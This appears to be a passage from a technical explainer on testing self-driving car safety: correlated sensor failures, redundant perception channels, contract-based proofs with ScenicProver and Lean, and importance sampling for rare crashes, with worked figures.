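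Different inputs helped much more. When five networks were given views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, the average correlation was about 0.24. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Training the networks to make different mistakes reduced the correlation further, to 0.15, but also made them much less accurate.

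Gottschalk and colleagues say that these results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another far more than two views of one digit do. The networks also made errors in up to 30% of cases, so the correlations may be weak evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 hours. The experiments are good evidence that separate training doesn't produce independence, but they don't measure the correlation in a real car.

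Some causes can affect every sensor at once, even if the sensors rely on different physics, and the vote between subsystems can't correct an error that they all share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in outward-looking sensors, describes independence as a reasonable assumption for some weather and lighting problems, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps working, but lists software and calibration faults as exceptions. A software fault can freeze or delay data before the car combines them. A calibration fault can shift the positions that the car calculates from its sensors, even though each sensor still appears to work.

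One reply is to separate more than the sensors, using channels that can each keep the car safe alone. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) recommends this, arguing that sensors with overlapping fields of view are redundant but not independent if the car needs all of them to build its picture of the scene. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes the approach as building two completely separate self-driving systems. One uses cameras and the other radar and lidar, and each builds a full model of the scene, according to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*.

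Separating the channels helps because a fault in one channel's software no longer corrupts the other's picture of the surroundings. A shared map, a shared clock or fog can still make both channels fail together, so the design reduces the correlation between their failures by an unknown amount. Mobileye also plans to check perception offline, using data from billions of miles driven by customers' cars. That is enough data to find many shared failures, as long as those cars carry both kinds of sensor and the errors don't depend on how the self-driving car moves.

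### Contracts between the parts

A contract states what a part guarantees and under what assumptions. For emergency braking, perception might guarantee a distance accurate to 0.1 metres, the controller might guarantee full braking whenever the measured distance is too short, and the brakes might guarantee that full braking slows the car by a certain amount per step. If each part's guarantees satisfy the next part's assumptions, a proof can show that the car never gets too close to the vehicle ahead. Comparing guarantees with assumptions would catch the mismatch between the planner that needs a report within 0.1 seconds and the perception system that takes 0.3.

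*ScenicProver*, a tool that extends the scenario language Scenic, applies this idea to systems with black-box parts. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- A formal proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verifies. The contract then holds with probability 1.
- Simulations, from which the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds.
- An assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification, with a probability and confidence level that the user supplies.

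If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is the union bound written in terms of success, so it holds even if the parts' failures are correlated. But the tool assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, for example because they come from separate batches of simulations. It can then multiply their confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence support a combined result at 99.8%.

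In the main example, a slow-moving car has to stay more than 5 metres behind another one. It has a radar that is accurate if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, a laser sensor that is accurate without rain or snow, and a camera with no guarantee of accuracy. The car uses the median of the three measured distances. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the camera's reading. A proof therefore covers all scenes with a wide enough vehicle and clear weather, about 35% of the total, and only the rest need simulation.

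The table compares this approach with simulating perception in all scenes. Each had eight hours of computing time.

| | Simulation in all scenes | Proof where possible, simulation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulations | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Simulations with an inaccurate distance | 220 | 197 |
| Scenes counted as correct because of the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
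| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row is one percentage point lower than the one above because the brakes' contract is assumed to hold with only 99% probability. According to *ScenicProver*, the combined approach gives a stronger result in 15 minutes than the other does in eight hours.

However, the two columns disagree. If perception never fails in the scenes that the proof covers, simulating all scenes should have produced about 130 inaccurate runs instead of 220. The measured success rate of 93.9% is below the combined approach's lower bound of 95.59%, and chance can hardly explain such a large gap. Perhaps the two tests sampled different conditions, or the simulated sensors didn't always meet the specifications that the proof assumes. In the second case, the bound for perception is wrong, even though Lean checked every proof correctly.

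A second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, has no such discrepancy. The proof covers 53% of scenes, those with good satellite reception and light enough wind. There were no failures in 1,752 simulations across all scenes, which gives a lower bound of 99.61%. Combining the proof with 1,738 simulations of the remaining scenes raised the bound to 99.81%.

The upper limit on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, about what we would expect when a proof removes half of the scenes from the test. To reduce the limit by a factor of 1,000 this way, the proof would have to cover 99.9% of scenes, and the sensors' specifications would have to be at least that reliable.

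Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. *ScenicProver* uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, and Lean checks the proofs, so it would reject a faulty one from the coding tool. Neither step verifies that a sensor's specification is true, and the resulting bounds apply only to the simulated system.

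### Using the split only to choose the runs

A tester can use the answers to the subproblems, such as the pair tables, only to choose which disturbances to try, which avoids combining probabilities. The tester then simulates the full system and weights each failure by its likelihood ratio, as in any importance sampling. Because each run's outcome comes from the full simulator, an error in the pair tables changes only the proposal distribution q. It doesn't bias the estimate, provided that q can produce every failing run that is possible under the disturbance model p. Dense reinforcement learning used its simple traffic model in much the same way.

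Every run still takes as long as a full simulation, so time is saved only by needing fewer runs. The tester also has to know the probabilities of whatever the proposal changes. This is straightforward for position errors with a known distribution, but nobody has one for all possible camera images.

The pairwise policy for the left turn doesn't meet the condition on q, because it disturbs only one driver per step. A simple fix is to draw a tenth of the runs from the ordinary disturbance model:

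q(τ) = 0.1 · p(τ) + 0.9 · q_split(τ)

Now the test can produce every possible failure, and no likelihood ratio can exceed 10. Even if the split doesn't help, the test needs at most ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

Suppose crashes caused by one driver have a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the split-based policy produces them in 20% of its runs, in the right proportions. With 10,000 runs, the tester sees about 1,800 of these crashes and estimates their probability to within about 2%. Plain Monte Carlo would need around 220 million runs for the same precision.

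Suppose there are also crashes that need two drivers, and these are ten times as likely, at 10⁻⁴. They can appear only in the 1,000 ordinary runs, so about 90% of such tests won't include one. In those tests, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, with a stated error of 2%, just as when importance sampling misses a dominating point. If one two-driver crash does appear, it gets a weight of 10 and the estimate jumps to about 10⁻³, which is nine times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but almost always far off in a single test.

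The tester can use the ordinary runs to put an upper limit on the probability of crashes that the split missed. If none of the 1,000 runs contains an unexpected kind of crash, the probability of such a crash is at most 0.3% per run, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million ordinary runs with no such crash, however good the split is at finding the crashes it was designed to find.
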